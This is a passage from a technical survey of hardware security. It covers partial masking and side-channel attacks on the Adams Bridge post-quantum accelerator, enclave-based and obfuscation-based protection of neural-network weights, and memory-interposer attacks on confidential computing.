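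## Masking one layer of a cryptographic transform: Adams Bridge

Adams Bridge is a cryptographic accelerator and runs no neural network. It is part of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust backed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. A root of trust is a small block inside a larger chip that checks the machine's firmware at start-up and lets other systems verify it. Adams Bridge provides Caliptra with two post-quantum algorithms, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers: ML-KEM, for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. According to *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026), the first release in October 2024 supported only ML-DSA, and version 2.0 added ML-KEM a year later.

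The designers masked one of the computation's seven or eight layers and relied on shuffling to protect the rest. Researchers have since used simulations to find which combinations of unmasked layers let an attacker recover the secret values, and how much signal each combination requires. None of the neural-network designs described so far has been analyzed this way.

### The transform and its butterflies

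Both algorithms multiply polynomials with 256 coefficients, which are whole numbers modulo a prime. The prime is 3,329 for ML-KEM and 8,380,417 for ML-DSA, so a coefficient takes 12 or 23 bits. To avoid the 65,536 multiplications that the direct method would take, the chip applies a number-theoretic transform (NTT), a relative of the Fourier transform, to both polynomials. It then multiplies the results position by position (pair by pair in ML-KEM) and converts the product back with the inverse transform (INTT). One polynomial comes from the secret key, and the other is usually public.

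The INTT has seven layers in ML-KEM and eight in ML-DSA, each with 128 small operations called butterflies. A butterfly takes two values, a and b, and a public factor w, and calculates

a′ = a + b and b′ = w · (a − b),

both modulo the prime. Suppose the modulus is 17, the factor is 2 and the inputs are 5 and 3. The outputs are 5 + 3 = 8 and 2 × (5 − 3) = 4.

Anyone who knows these two outputs can calculate the inputs. Multiplying by 9 undoes the factor 2, because 2 × 9 = 18 leaves the remainder 1. Multiplying the second output, 4, by 9 gives 36, which reduces to 2. The inputs add up to 8 and differ by 2, so they are 5 and 3. In the same way, any two of the butterfly's four values determine the other two.

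This makes the whole INTT reversible. An attacker who could read all 256 values after any one layer could work back through the earlier layers, masked or not, to the INTT's inputs. These depend only on the secret key and on data the attacker usually knows.

### One masked layer and 64 starting positions

Butterflies are easy to mask because they only add, subtract and multiply by a public number. The chip can process each share separately, as it can for a weighted sum.

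*Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, a set of slides by Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, two of the designers at Microsoft, reports a sixfold area overhead for masking only the position-by-position multiplication and the first INTT layer. Signing takes 37% longer and ML-KEM 10% longer. The first INTT layer takes four times as long as it would without masking. After that layer, the chip adds the two shares together and runs the remaining layers unmasked. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* gives the area of the protected accelerator as 0.11 square millimetres on a 5-nanometre process.

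The designers chose these stages because they are the easiest to attack with correlation power analysis (CPA). Before the INTT, each product in ML-DSA depends on one secret 23-bit number, so an attacker has about 8 million values to try. A butterfly in a later layer has two 23-bit inputs, and the designers argue that an attacker has to guess both together, which takes 2⁴⁶ (about 70 trillion) guesses. For ML-KEM, they count eight unknown 12-bit values per butterfly, or 2⁹⁶ guesses. As with a neuron that exposes only its final sum, the protection comes from mixing several unknowns before the attacker can see anything.

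The chip also shuffles the order of operations in every layer. It uses four random bits to choose one of 16 blocks to start with and two more to choose one of four positions within a block, then continues in the usual order and wraps around. This gives 64 possible orders, or 6 bits of randomness, compared with about 296 bits for a full random permutation of 64 operations. Dubey and colleagues shuffled the neurons of their masked network with a similar rotation.

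Ray Iskander and Khaled Kirah analysed this design in *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*. The figures here come from the third version, which corrected many results in the first two. They calculated that a rotation and a full permutation would each multiply the number of traces an attacker needs by 64² = 4,096 if the traces contained no hints about position. But an attacker who recognises one operation in a rotation knows where all the others are. With moderately strong hints, the factor fell to 7.3 for the rotation but stayed at 4,096 for the permutation. Nobody has measured how strong such hints are on Adams Bridge.

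The designers also state that the number of possible orders multiplies from layer to layer. For the seven unmasked layers of ML-DSA, this gives 64⁷, or about 4.4 trillion, combinations. In Iskander and Kirah's reconstruction of the argument, combining these with the guesses per butterfly brings the attack to about 2⁸⁸ steps. An attacker who can find each layer's starting position separately has only 448 possibilities to try, 64 for each of the seven layers.

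### How belief propagation combines weak evidence

The figures of 2⁴⁶ and 2⁹⁶ apply to an attacker who tests guesses for one butterfly at a time. Belief propagation works on all the butterflies together. The attacker first uses the traces to assign a probability to every possible value at every point in the transform. The algorithm then updates the probabilities at each butterfly's inputs and outputs to make them consistent with one another.

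In the example with modulus 17, suppose the traces narrow the first input to 5 or 6, the second to 3 or 4, and the first output to 8 or 11. The four possible pairs of inputs add up to 8, 9, 9 and 10, and only 5 + 3 = 8 matches a candidate for the output. The attacker now knows both inputs and can calculate the second output, 4, without having measured it.

Each output is also an input to a butterfly in the next layer, where it helps to identify further values. Evidence can also pass backwards, so measurements of later layers help to identify the values inside the masked one. The attacker repeats the updates until the probabilities settle, up to 30 times in many of the simulations. Because the connections form loops, the same evidence can return to where it started, and the method may settle on values that are consistent with each other but wrong.

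An exact update of one butterfly requires going through every pair of values, which takes about 11 million steps for ML-KEM and 70 trillion for ML-DSA. The ML-DSA count is too large for a transform with 1,024 butterflies, so the simulations of complete transforms cover only ML-KEM. Their results may not carry over to ML-DSA.

Iskander and Kirah compare the 448 attempts at finding starting positions, rounded up to 512 (2⁹), with the designers' 2⁴⁶ guesses, a gap of 37 bits. The two numbers count different things, since each attempt is a complete run of belief propagation. For ML-DSA, the exact calculation would take about 2⁷⁰ steps in total, more than 2⁴⁶. Iskander and Kirah therefore state that the gap is not a reduction in the attacker's total work.

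The count of 512 also appears to cover only one set of starting positions. The chip draws new positions for each run, so an attacker who combines many traces has to find the positions for each trace.

The paper's estimate for attacking ML-DSA is also too favourable to the attacker. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, it puts the work at about 2²⁷ guesses, partly because it counts one unknown per butterfly instead of two. The paper justifies this on the grounds that one output determines the other, but in the example an output of 8 fits 17 different pairs of inputs, each with a different second output.

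### Recovering the secret values in simulation

Iskander and Kirah simulated the complete INTT of ML-KEM, with 896 butterflies and 2,048 values. The attacker had no measurements of the inputs, which the chip masks, but had a noisy measurement of every value after each of the seven layers. These included the outputs of the masked layer, because the chip adds the two shares at the end of that layer.

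The results depend on SNR×N, the signal-to-noise ratio of one trace multiplied by the number of traces. If the chip repeats the calculation, averaging N traces divides the variance of the noise by N, so 1,000 traces with an SNR of 1 are as useful as 10,000 with an SNR of 0.1. At an SNR×N of 500, the attack recovered all 256 inputs in 3 of 10 runs. At 1,500 it succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, and at 3,000 it succeeded in all 10 runs. With so few runs, the true success rate at 3,000 could be as low as 72%.

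With corrected test data, a simulation of the circuit gave an SNR of 0.00096 for the butterflies, which raises the number of traces from 3,000 to about 3.1 million. The original, faulty data gave an SNR of 0.0027, which implied about 1.1 million traces. Recording 1.1 million traces would take almost eight days at 100 traces per minute, a typical rate for an electromagnetic probe.

Even this may overstate what an attacker could learn. The simulations assume that each measurement shows the value itself plus random noise, and that the attacker knows exactly how the noise behaves. At an SNR×N of 3,000, one such measurement provides 5.5 of the 11.7 bits needed to identify a value. Real circuits mostly leak a count of bits instead. A 12-bit value has only 13 possible counts, so one count provides at most 3.7 bits, however many traces the attacker averages.

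An attack may still succeed with that much less information. Iskander and Kirah cite earlier researchers who recovered a key from a single trace of an NTT on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, using 213 templates based on the number of 1 bits. The software they attacked had no shuffling, and a microcontroller handles far fewer values at once than Adams Bridge.

### Choosing which layers to mask

The same simulations show how the attacker's effort changes if the designer masks other layers. The attacker then gets no measurements of those layers' outputs. The table compares some of the options.

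| Layers with hidden outputs | Layers the attacker can measure | Full recoveries at SNR×N = 5,000 | Full recoveries at a higher SNR×N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 7 | 30 of 30 | – |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 78 of 80 | – |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1, 2, 6 and 7 | 0 of 60 | 12 of 12 at 20,000 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 5 at 500,000 |
| 1 | 2 to 7 | – | 50 of 50 at 50,000 |

Three of these options hide the same number of layers, but the difficulty of the attack differs by a factor of about 100. Hiding every second layer barely helps, because each hidden value lies between two that the attacker can measure. Hiding three consecutive middle layers raises the threshold for full recovery from 5,000 to 20,000. The attack needs about 100 times as much signal when four consecutive layers are visible as when the four visible layers are spread out. Iskander and Kirah attribute this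 to the distance between the two inputs of a butterfly, which doubles from layer to layer. Measurements from spread-out layers therefore link both nearby and distant values, while those from neighbouring layers contain largely the same information.

They recommend masking the middle layers because it takes fewer resources than masking every layer, but by their results, masking the last three would be better. Masking the first three also did better than masking the middle, since the attack did not recover all the inputs at 50,000 from layers 4 to 7 alone. Masking the first three would suit Adams Bridge, which already keeps the values in shares during the first layer and could do so for two more. However, there is less evidence for masking either end than for masking the middle, with only five runs at each of the higher settings for layers 1 to 4.

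None of these choices makes recovery impossible. Masking more layers multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs, and a designer has to judge whether the increase is worth the added area. If masking adds the same area to every layer, masking three of the seven layers adds 43% of the area that masking all of them would.

### Corrections and leakage tests

Earlier versions of the paper made stronger claims for masking particular layers. They listed four conditions that the layers visible to an attacker had to meet, including that the first layer's outputs be visible, and stated that masking three consecutive middle layers prevented recovery. The third version retracts these claims because of an error in the program, which checked only the INTT's inputs to decide when to stop. If the nearest measurements were two or more layers away, no evidence had reached those inputs after the first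 round, so the program detected no change and stopped. Iskander and Kirah had taken this result as proof that the traces contained no information. With the error corrected, the attack succeeded without the first layer's outputs in all 50 runs at 50,000.

They also withdrew their more pessimistic scenarios for ML-DSA, which had used gains from an ML-KEM example with only eight coefficients. The paper now contains no belief propagation result for full-size ML-DSA.

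Another correction reversed the result of a leakage test. The earlier versions reported that the butterflies in the masked part of the INTT passed, with a maximum t-value of 3.36. In that test, half of the coefficients were always zero, and the random masks were not properly independent of the random data. With corrected inputs, the t-value was 5.98 for 1,000 traces per set and 13.18 for 10,000, both above the limit of 4.5.

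This failure could be due to leakage from the unmasked second layer, so it does not prove that the masking of the first layer is faulty. The chip processes two layers in each pass, and the test covered the whole first pass. The test also used simulated switching activity instead of measurements from a chip.

The designers measured a working version on an FPGA and report the opposite result. In *Adams Bridge Accelerator*, Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues (2026) write that tests with up to a million traces confirm that first-order leakage has been eliminated in critical parts of the circuit. The slides show separate tests of the multiplication and the INTT for both algorithms, all within the limit of 4.5. The designers accept that the unmasked layers leak but, as quoted by Iskander and Kirah, consider exploiting this "entirely impractical". They limit this claim to attackers who cannot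 first study an identical device with known keys. But the circuit design is public, so an attacker could build such a device from an FPGA.

The shuffle may partly explain why the INTT passed the t-test although most of its layers are unmasked. With 64 possible starting positions, each average the test compares mixes signals from many operations. An attacker who works out the starting position in each trace can undo this mixing. Belief propagation also combines measurements from many moments, whereas the t-test evaluates each moment separately.

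Iskander and Kirah did not recover a key from hardware. As of September 2026, they knew of no published attack that had recovered one from Adams Bridge hardware with its countermeasures switched on. The lack of such an attack is the strongest evidence in the designers' favour, though few groups have attempted one.

### Unmasked stages before the transform

An attacker can begin with a stage other than the INTT. Researchers at Florida Atlantic University recovered secret keys from the October 2024 version of Adams Bridge on an FPGA, using ordinary CPA and about 10,000 traces. They attacked a multiplication by the secret key whose modular reduction (taking the remainder after division by the prime) ran without masking, outside the protected mode. Based on the corrected SNR, the simulated attack on the INTT would need about 300 times as many traces.

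Saarinen (2025), in *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, found that the first full release also handled the secret key without masking before the multiplication. He simulated about 11,000 signatures and counted how many bits changed in each clock cycle. The highest t-value, 185.5, occurred when the chip unpacked the stored key, and the chip also leaked while transforming the key with the NTT. It splits the values into shares only after these steps.

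Simulated traces contain no measurement noise, so such high t-values do not mean a real attack would be easy. Saarinen points out that Adams Bridge may be safe in practice because it moves many bits at once, which leaves an attacker with little information about any one of them. CPA also requires the secret to be combined with inputs that vary from trace to trace. There are no such inputs while the chip unpacks the key, so an attacker would need templates from a similar device instead.

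The designers use the same argument to leave key generation unprotected. Their slides also describe saving memory by storing only a short seed, from which the chip regenerates the key before signing. An attacker could then record the same key generation many times and average out the noise. Averaging could make a template attack easier, though it does not help with CPA. Masking more layers of the INTT would have no effect on such a template attack.

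### Checking masked circuits without measurements

Engineers can also check a circuit design for masking errors before the chip is built. Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware*, used a program that looks for wires whose signal depends on both shares of the same secret and so might reveal it. The program took 8.7 seconds to check all 30 masked modules of Adams Bridge in a design of 1.17 million logic cells.

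That first check examined each clock cycle separately, but shares can also meet several cycles later, after passing through separate registers. When the researchers traced the shares across cycles, they found wires that depended on both shares in 12 modules that had passed the first check.

A wire that depends on both shares may still be safe if fresh randomness hides the secret. Suppose a chip that works modulo 16 has split 7 into 12 and 11. A wire that carries 12 + 11 would reveal the secret. If the chip adds a new random number r to the first share before adding the second, the wire carries 12 + r + 11, which reveals nothing about the secret because it is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15.

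The researchers therefore applied a second test to the circuit that performs modular reduction for ML-KEM. They proved 198 of the 363 suspect wires secure and left 165 for engineers to examine. Some of those may also be safe, since the test can't recognise every safe wire. The proofs assume no glitches, the brief wrong values that made masked adders so large in BoMaNet. The designers regard some of the flagged places as deliberate compromises.

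*Prime-Field PINI* (2026) used machine-checked proofs to examine two masked stages in combination. In its model, the output of a masked butterfly is perfectly random, but the modular reduction that follows can map two different masks to the same value, which makes some values more likely than others. Adams Bridge adds no fresh randomness between the two stages. According to the proofs, adding it would make the value passed between them uniformly random again. Each stage can therefore pass a check on its own while the combination leaks. In version 2.1, the designers rebuilt the masked reduction and removed its conversions between arithmetic and Boolean shares, but their slides do not mention fresh randomness between the stages.

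### What carries over to neural networks

None of these researchers tested a neural network, but the differences between the two computations suggest which results would still hold.

Most neural-network layers lose information, whereas a butterfly loses none. The earlier example neuron, with weights 4 and −2 and bias 1, outputs 0 for the inputs 3 and 7 and also for 3 and 9. An attacker who sees this zero learns only that the sum was not positive. Even without ReLU, the inputs to a layer that turns 784 inputs into 300 outputs cannot be uniquely recovered from its outputs, and rounding to 8 bits removes further detail. Measurements of later layers therefore reveal much less about earlier values than they do in the INTT. Masking the first layers of a neural network should protect them better against this kind of attack than masking the same share of an INTT.

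The factors in a butterfly are public, but an attacker has to recover the weights that connect a network's layers. If the factor in the modulo-17 example were secret, the outputs 8 and 4 would fit 16 pairs of inputs instead of one. Each neuron also combines hundreds of values instead of two, which makes the relationship between its inputs and output harder to exploit. But the weights stay the same from one inference to the next, so an attacker can collect evidence about them from many inputs.

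The closest parallel is a public model that processes private data. The attacker then knows all the connections and wants to find the input. Belief propagation could combine the many multiplications that use each pixel, much as Batina and colleagues combined 20 or more to recover an input from a single trace. But a user may submit a picture only once, in which case the attacker can't average a million traces to make up for a weak signal.

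Attackers can also accept more errors when copying a neural network than when recovering a key. To get an ML-DSA key from INTT values, an attacker has to solve a further mathematical problem, and even a few wrong values can make this fail. In Iskander and Kirah's experiments with 64 coefficients, this step always succeeded when all of them were correct, but only 47% of the time when 1% were wrong and 6% when 5% were wrong. The DeepSteal attack showed that a stolen neural network can work well even if many of its weights are inexact. Copying a network might therefore take fewer traces than recovering a key.

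The ranking of INTT layers does not apply to neural networks, because it depends on the regular pattern in which butterflies connect ever more distant values, and neural networks are connected differently. In a residual network such as ResNet, for instance, a block's input is also added directly to the output of the block's layers, so some information about the input bypasses any masking applied only to those layers. A designer choosing which layers to mask would have to simulate attacks on the particular network with different sets of layers exposed, as Iskander and Kirah did for all 35 ways of leaving four of the seven INTT layers exposed.

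## Keeping some layers in a secure enclave

A developer who installs a neural network on customers' phones or computers can't redesign the chips, and the owner of a device can read its ordinary memory. Many processors have a secure enclave, a region whose memory the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read. If the whole network runs inside the enclave, the owner sees only its answers, but the network runs very slowly. In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), Zhang, Gong and colleagues measured 1.6 to 7.7 images per second for three image classifiers in Intel's SGX enclave, compared with 103 to 495 on the same computer's GPU.

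Consumer GPUs have no secure enclave. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, has one, but *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it cost about $30,000 in June 2024, while the consumer RTX 4090 cost less than $2,000. Developers have therefore tried to keep only the sensitive parts of a network in the CPU's enclave and run the rest on an unprotected GPU.

### Five ways to divide a network

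Zhang and colleagues sorted ten designs into five groups and tested one from each. DarkneTZ keeps the last layer in the enclave, and Serdab keeps the first four. Magnitude protects the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values. SOTER protects a random 20% of the layers. ShadowNet keeps only non-linear layers such as ReLU in the enclave and sends the GPU disguised versions of the convolutional weights.

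A disguise has to be easy for the enclave to undo. Suppose the enclave multiplies the example neuron's weights, 4 and −2, by a secret factor of 3 and gives the GPU 12 and −6. For inputs 3 and 5, the GPU returns 36 − 30 = 6. The enclave divides by 3 to get 2, then adds the bias and applies ReLU itself. The GPU does all the multiplications by weights, leaving the enclave only one division per neuron to undo the disguise. SOTER disguises its exposed layers this way. ShadowNet does too, and also rearranges the kernels.

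### How much the exposed parts reveal

The designers of these systems had generally assumed that the exposed part was of little use alone. Zhang and colleagues tested the systems against an attacker who also has a public pre-trained model with the same or an equivalent architecture. The attacker copies every exposed weight into the public model, then trains the result on images labelled by the victim's network. The network returns only the most likely class for each image, and the attacker is allowed fewer labelled images than 1% of the original training set.

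The table averages results for 12 combinations of three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16) and four image datasets. The last column shows how often the attacker correctly guessed whether an image had been in the private training data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the enclave holds | Design | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Correct guesses about training data |
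|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 84.2% | 69.6% |
| Last layer | DarkneTZ | 78.3% | 63.9% |
| First four layers | Serdab | 78.8% | 67.0% |
| Largest 1% of weights | Magnitude | 76.0% | 62.3% |
| Random 20% of layers | SOTER | 73.1% | 58.0% |
| Non-linear layers, with the rest disguised | ShadowNet | 78.2% | 69.8% |
| Separately trained private parts | TEESlice | 29.1% | 50.0% |
| Everything | – | 24.3% | 50.0% |

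The first five designs lowered the copy's accuracy by only 5 to 11 percentage points, while full protection lowered it by 60. ShadowNet's disguise gave little protection, because the attacker could recover 95% of the disguised weights.

The figure for full protection is very low partly because the attacker had few labelled images. In the DeepSteal experiments described earlier, a substitute trained on about 8% of the original data reached 72.7% accuracy without any stolen weights. An attacker who can collect that many labels would gain less from the exposed layers than the table suggests.

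Moving more layers into the enclave usually doesn't help until most of the network is inside. Reducing the copy's accuracy to the level of full protection required running between 82% and 95% of the arithmetic in the enclave on average, depending on the design. No dependable rule existed for choosing the amount. When the enclave held AlexNet's deepest layers, 39% of the arithmetic was enough for two of the image sets, but the other two needed all of it.

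### Why a public model helps to rebuild hidden layers

Developers often fine-tune a public model, meaning they train it further on their own data. This usually changes each weight only a little, so the public weights are a good first guess for the hidden ones.

Suppose the example neuron, with weights 4 and −2 and bias 1, comes from a public model, and fine-tuning changes the weights to 4.2 and −1.9. For inputs 3 and 5, the public neuron outputs 3 and the private one outputs 4.1. If the enclave hides only the second weight, the attacker can combine the exposed 4.2 with the public −2 to get an output of 3.6. Further training on a few labelled examples can then correct much of the remaining error.

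A developer normally replaces the last layer to suit the new task, so the public version doesn't help an attacker recover it. But the layer is small, with only 5,130 of the about 11 million weights and biases in a ten-class ResNet-18. An attacker who has the earlier layers can compute the same features and needs only enough examples to train a new last layer on them.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to developers training the whole network on private data before dividing it, which spreads private information through all the weights. Their tests don't cover networks trained from scratch. An attacker targeting such a network would have no close public version of the layers inside the enclave, but could still read the private weights in the layers outside it.

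### TEESlice: dividing the network before training

TEESlice, the remedy Zhang and colleagues propose, divides the network before training. The backbone is a public model whose weights never change. The developer adds small layers called slices and trains only those on private data. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and contributes to the input of a later one. The slice is 18 times smaller than that later layer.

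Training starts with many slices, each with a factor that determines how strongly it affects the result. The program removes the slices with the smallest factors, retrains the rest, and repeats while accuracy stays above 99% of the original network's. The remaining slices run in the enclave with the backbone's non-linear layers, and the GPU does the backbone's multiplications.

The backbone's weights are public, but the values passing through it depend on the slices. An attacker who could read those values could calculate what each slice had contributed and solve for its weights. The enclave therefore adds a random number to every value it sends to the GPU. This applies the idea of masking to the link between two devices.

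Suppose the calculation is modulo 17, the public weights are 4 and −2, and the inputs are 3 and 5. The enclave draws the random numbers 16 and 9, adds them to the inputs to get 19 and 14, and sends these to the GPU reduced to 2 and 14. The GPU calculates 8 − 28 = −20, which reduces to 14. The enclave has already calculated the same weighted sum for the random numbers, 64 − 18 = 46, which reduces to 12. It subtracts 12 from 14 to get 2, the correct result.

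Computing the value that removes the random mask from the GPU's result takes as much arithmetic as the GPU's own task, but the enclave or the developer can do it before a request arrives. Each set of random numbers is safe for only one use. If the enclave masks two inputs with the same set, the attacker can subtract one masked input from the other and learn the difference between the real inputs.

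TEESlice also checks the GPU's results. For a layer with weight matrix W, the enclave picks a secret random vector s and calculates Ws in advance. When the GPU returns hW for an input h, the enclave checks that (hW)s equals h(Ws). Both sides only require multiplying by a vector, so the check takes far less work than repeating the layer. It would catch most faults in the GPU's multiplications as well as deliberate cheating.

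Designs that reduce this preparation can introduce new weaknesses. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes how SOTER checks the GPU with test inputs made by combining a few stored ones. An attacker who has collected enough test inputs could recognise later ones as combinations of these, answer them correctly and return false results for all other inputs.

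In the experiments, TEESlice's enclave did about 5% of the arithmetic, and the stolen copies were only slightly more accurate than under full protection. The system processed 41 to 86 images per second, on average 18 times as many as the enclave alone. The slices took 40% of the time, moving data between the enclave and the GPU took 36%, the non-linear layers took 21%, and the GPU's work took less than 3%.

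TEESlice roughly preserves accuracy on average but not in every case, although Zhang and colleagues write that it loses none. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100, for example, fell from 79.9% to 76.8%. The method also requires a suitable public model and new training, so a developer can't simply apply it to a finished network.

For language models, the slices can use LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two matrices of width 8 contain 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Li and colleagues report that TEESlice with LoRA protected language models as effectively as running them entirely in the enclave. According to *SecureInfer* (2025), choosing layers by depth or weight size suits language models badly because the sensitive information is spread across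 many layers and attention heads.

### Disguised weights in language models

Most recent designs for language models disguise the weights instead. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such schemes and found that seven changed the columns of a weight matrix, mainly by reordering or rescaling them, but preserved their directions. The paper's attack, ArrowMatch, compares these directions with those in the public model.

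Suppose a public matrix has the columns (4, −2) and (1, 3), which fine-tuning changes to (4.2, −1.9) and (1.1, 2.8). The enclave multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 2, then swaps them. The attacker sees (2.2, 5.6) and (12.6, −5.7). The usual measure of direction is the cosine,

cos = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 for two columns that point the same way. For (12.6, −5.7), the cosine is 0.999 with the first public column and −0.10 with the second, so the attacker knows which one it came from. The disguised column is 3.09 times as long as the public one. Dividing by 3.09 gives about (4.07, −1.84), close to the private weights, and training on a few labelled examples can correct the rest.

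In tests on models such as BERT, GPT-2 and a vision transformer, copies of partly protected models were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies of fully protected ones. With no protection, the copies were 1.70 times as accurate.

Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak to hide the directions as well. It replaces each column wᵢ with

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that differ from column to column and v is one secret vector added to all of them in different amounts. It then shuffles the columns. Removing v's contribution takes the enclave only one multiplication of the input by a vector, and ArrowMatch did little better against this disguise than against full protection.

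A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, using the fact that every column contains the same v. A singular value decomposition, which finds the strongest shared directions in a matrix, reveals the direction of v. The attacker removes this direction from all the columns and matches what remains with the public model. This is like identifying objects that have each been moved up or down by a different amount by ignoring their heights and comparing their positions on the ground. In BERT, a column has 768 dimensions, so losing one barely affects the match.

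The attack needed no queries to the victim's model and no training data. It matched at least 99.92% of columns correctly in six tests, and the rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs. Liu and colleagues also rejected ArrowCloak's claim to be as hard to break as Learning with Errors, a problem behind much post-quantum cryptography. ArrowCloak's designers had rewritten its equation to resemble Learning with Errors, but the claim requires showing that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve Learning with Errors.

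Adding more secret vectors weakens the attack. With 512 of them in BERT, the attacker still matched 99.98% of the columns, but the rebuilt model agreed with the original on only 48% of inputs. This is no better than guessing, since the task was to label film reviews as positive or negative. Liu and colleagues stress that the disguise still leaks structure, but by this measure it protected the model. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, however, undoing 512 vectors takes 2 × 768 × 512 multiplications per input, a third more than running the undisguised layer in the enclave.

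Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed in September that seven published disguises are all special cases of

(W + S + L) D Π,

where W is the private weight matrix, S changes a few scattered entries, L adds a few shared directions, D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them. Their attack, Collapse, reverses the combination. Some enclaves change the disguise every few requests so that an attacker can't study it for long. Collapse takes advantage of this by comparing four or more disguised versions of the same weights, which helps it separate the changing disguise from the fixed weights.

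The copies averaged 90.0% to 90.6% accuracy against five published disguises and the full combination, compared with 91.1% for unprotected models and 62.5% under full protection. The tests covered BERT, a vision transformer and two Qwen language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. One disguise, LoRO, hides the weights behind L alone. Xiong and colleagues (2025) had reported in *LoRO* that inference took 1.49 times as long, compared with 112 times in an enclave, and that attackers gained nothing from the disguised weights.

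Zhou and colleagues then proposed mixing the columns with one another, and likewise the rows. This reduced the copies' accuracy to 62.2%, but they tested it only against the existing form of Collapse, and ArrowCloak had also resisted the attack it was designed to stop. Zhou and colleagues say they don't claim general security.

Such disguises are also still slow. In their prototype, one of BERT's 12 blocks took 903 milliseconds, of which the GPU's calculations took less than 5. Undoing the disguise and moving data took most of the rest, so a faster GPU would make almost no difference. Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the same dilemma in *SLIM*: schemes with security guarantees are slow because they use the enclave so often, and the fast ones are insecure.

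### Extending the enclave to the accelerator

If the accelerator is inside the protected boundary, the designer doesn't have to decide which layers are sensitive. *ASGARD* does this for accelerators built into Arm chips and reports almost no increase in run time. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) protects language models on mobile devices with TrustZone, Arm's enclave. One difficulty is that keeping the model in the enclave's memory takes a lot of space, while loading it for each use delays the answer.

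On servers, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs follow the same approach. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that they need the host processor to provide an enclave that protects a whole virtual machine, using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The customer's software runs in this enclave and exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. Before sending anything secret, the customer asks for an attestation. This statement, signed with a key inside the hardware, identifies the chips and confirms that their protection is on.

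The table shows how the data are protected in the H100, which belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and in the newer Blackwell generation.

| Where the data are | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Processor memory of the virtual machine | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink connections between GPUs | Sources disagree | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, with access control | Sources disagree |

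*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the H100's NVLink as unprotected and expects Blackwell chips to encrypt both NVLink and GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that both generations encrypt NVLink and neither encrypts GPU memory. The 2025 paper appeared before cloud providers offered Blackwell chips in confidential mode, so its claim about their memory was not tested. *CloakLM* says GPU memory is left unencrypted because the GPU reads its weights so often that encryption would slow it down too much. A customer should therefore assume that the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory in both generations.

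Access control stops other software from reading this memory, but its protection against physical probing comes from the package. The memory chips sit inside the same package as the processor cores, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes, so an attacker has no exposed memory module to tap. According to the same study, NVIDIA publishes too little for outsiders to judge how well the system resists attacks.

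Encrypting a link slows each transfer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that data crossed PCIe in encrypted blocks of about 517 kilobytes. Every command to the GPU adds a fixed delay, and the delay on NVLink grows with the amount of data the GPUs exchange.

Confidential mode does not defend against attacks like BarraCUDA, because the GPU still has to multiply unencrypted weights and a probe can measure that computation.

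### Attacks on the memory of processor enclaves

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the processor enclaves that confidential GPUs and many on-device designs rely on. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Memory type | What the interposer does | Enclaves attacked | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | Intel SGX | About $1,000 |
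| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory accesses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

The processors encrypt everything they write to memory, but the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted text. If an address can hold only a few different values, an observer sees only a few encrypted texts there and can work out which value each one represents. WireTap and TEE.fail build a dictionary of these matches. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the method works on Intel's newer server processors with DDR5 memory.

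Battering RAM interferes with the traffic instead. The interposer behaves normally while the machine starts up and checks its memory, then redirects some accesses so that the processor reads encrypted data from the wrong place or an outdated copy. Keysight (2025) attributes both DDR4 attacks to the processors encrypting their memory without verifying that the data are unaltered and current.

An attacker has to open the machine and install the interposer, so a network connection alone is not enough. In a data centre, the likely attackers are staff or someone who handled the hardware before it was installed. Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from the operator, but Intel says its protection still does not cover physical attacks of this type. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix for TEE.fail.

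For confidential GPUs, the most serious result is the theft of attestation keys. With a stolen key, an operator can sign a false statement that the machine is protected. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that attackers can then run AI workloads without any enclave protection. The customer's check succeeds, so the customer sends the model, and the operator can read the weights. The operator doesn't have to touch the GPU, so encrypting its memory wouldn't prevent this.

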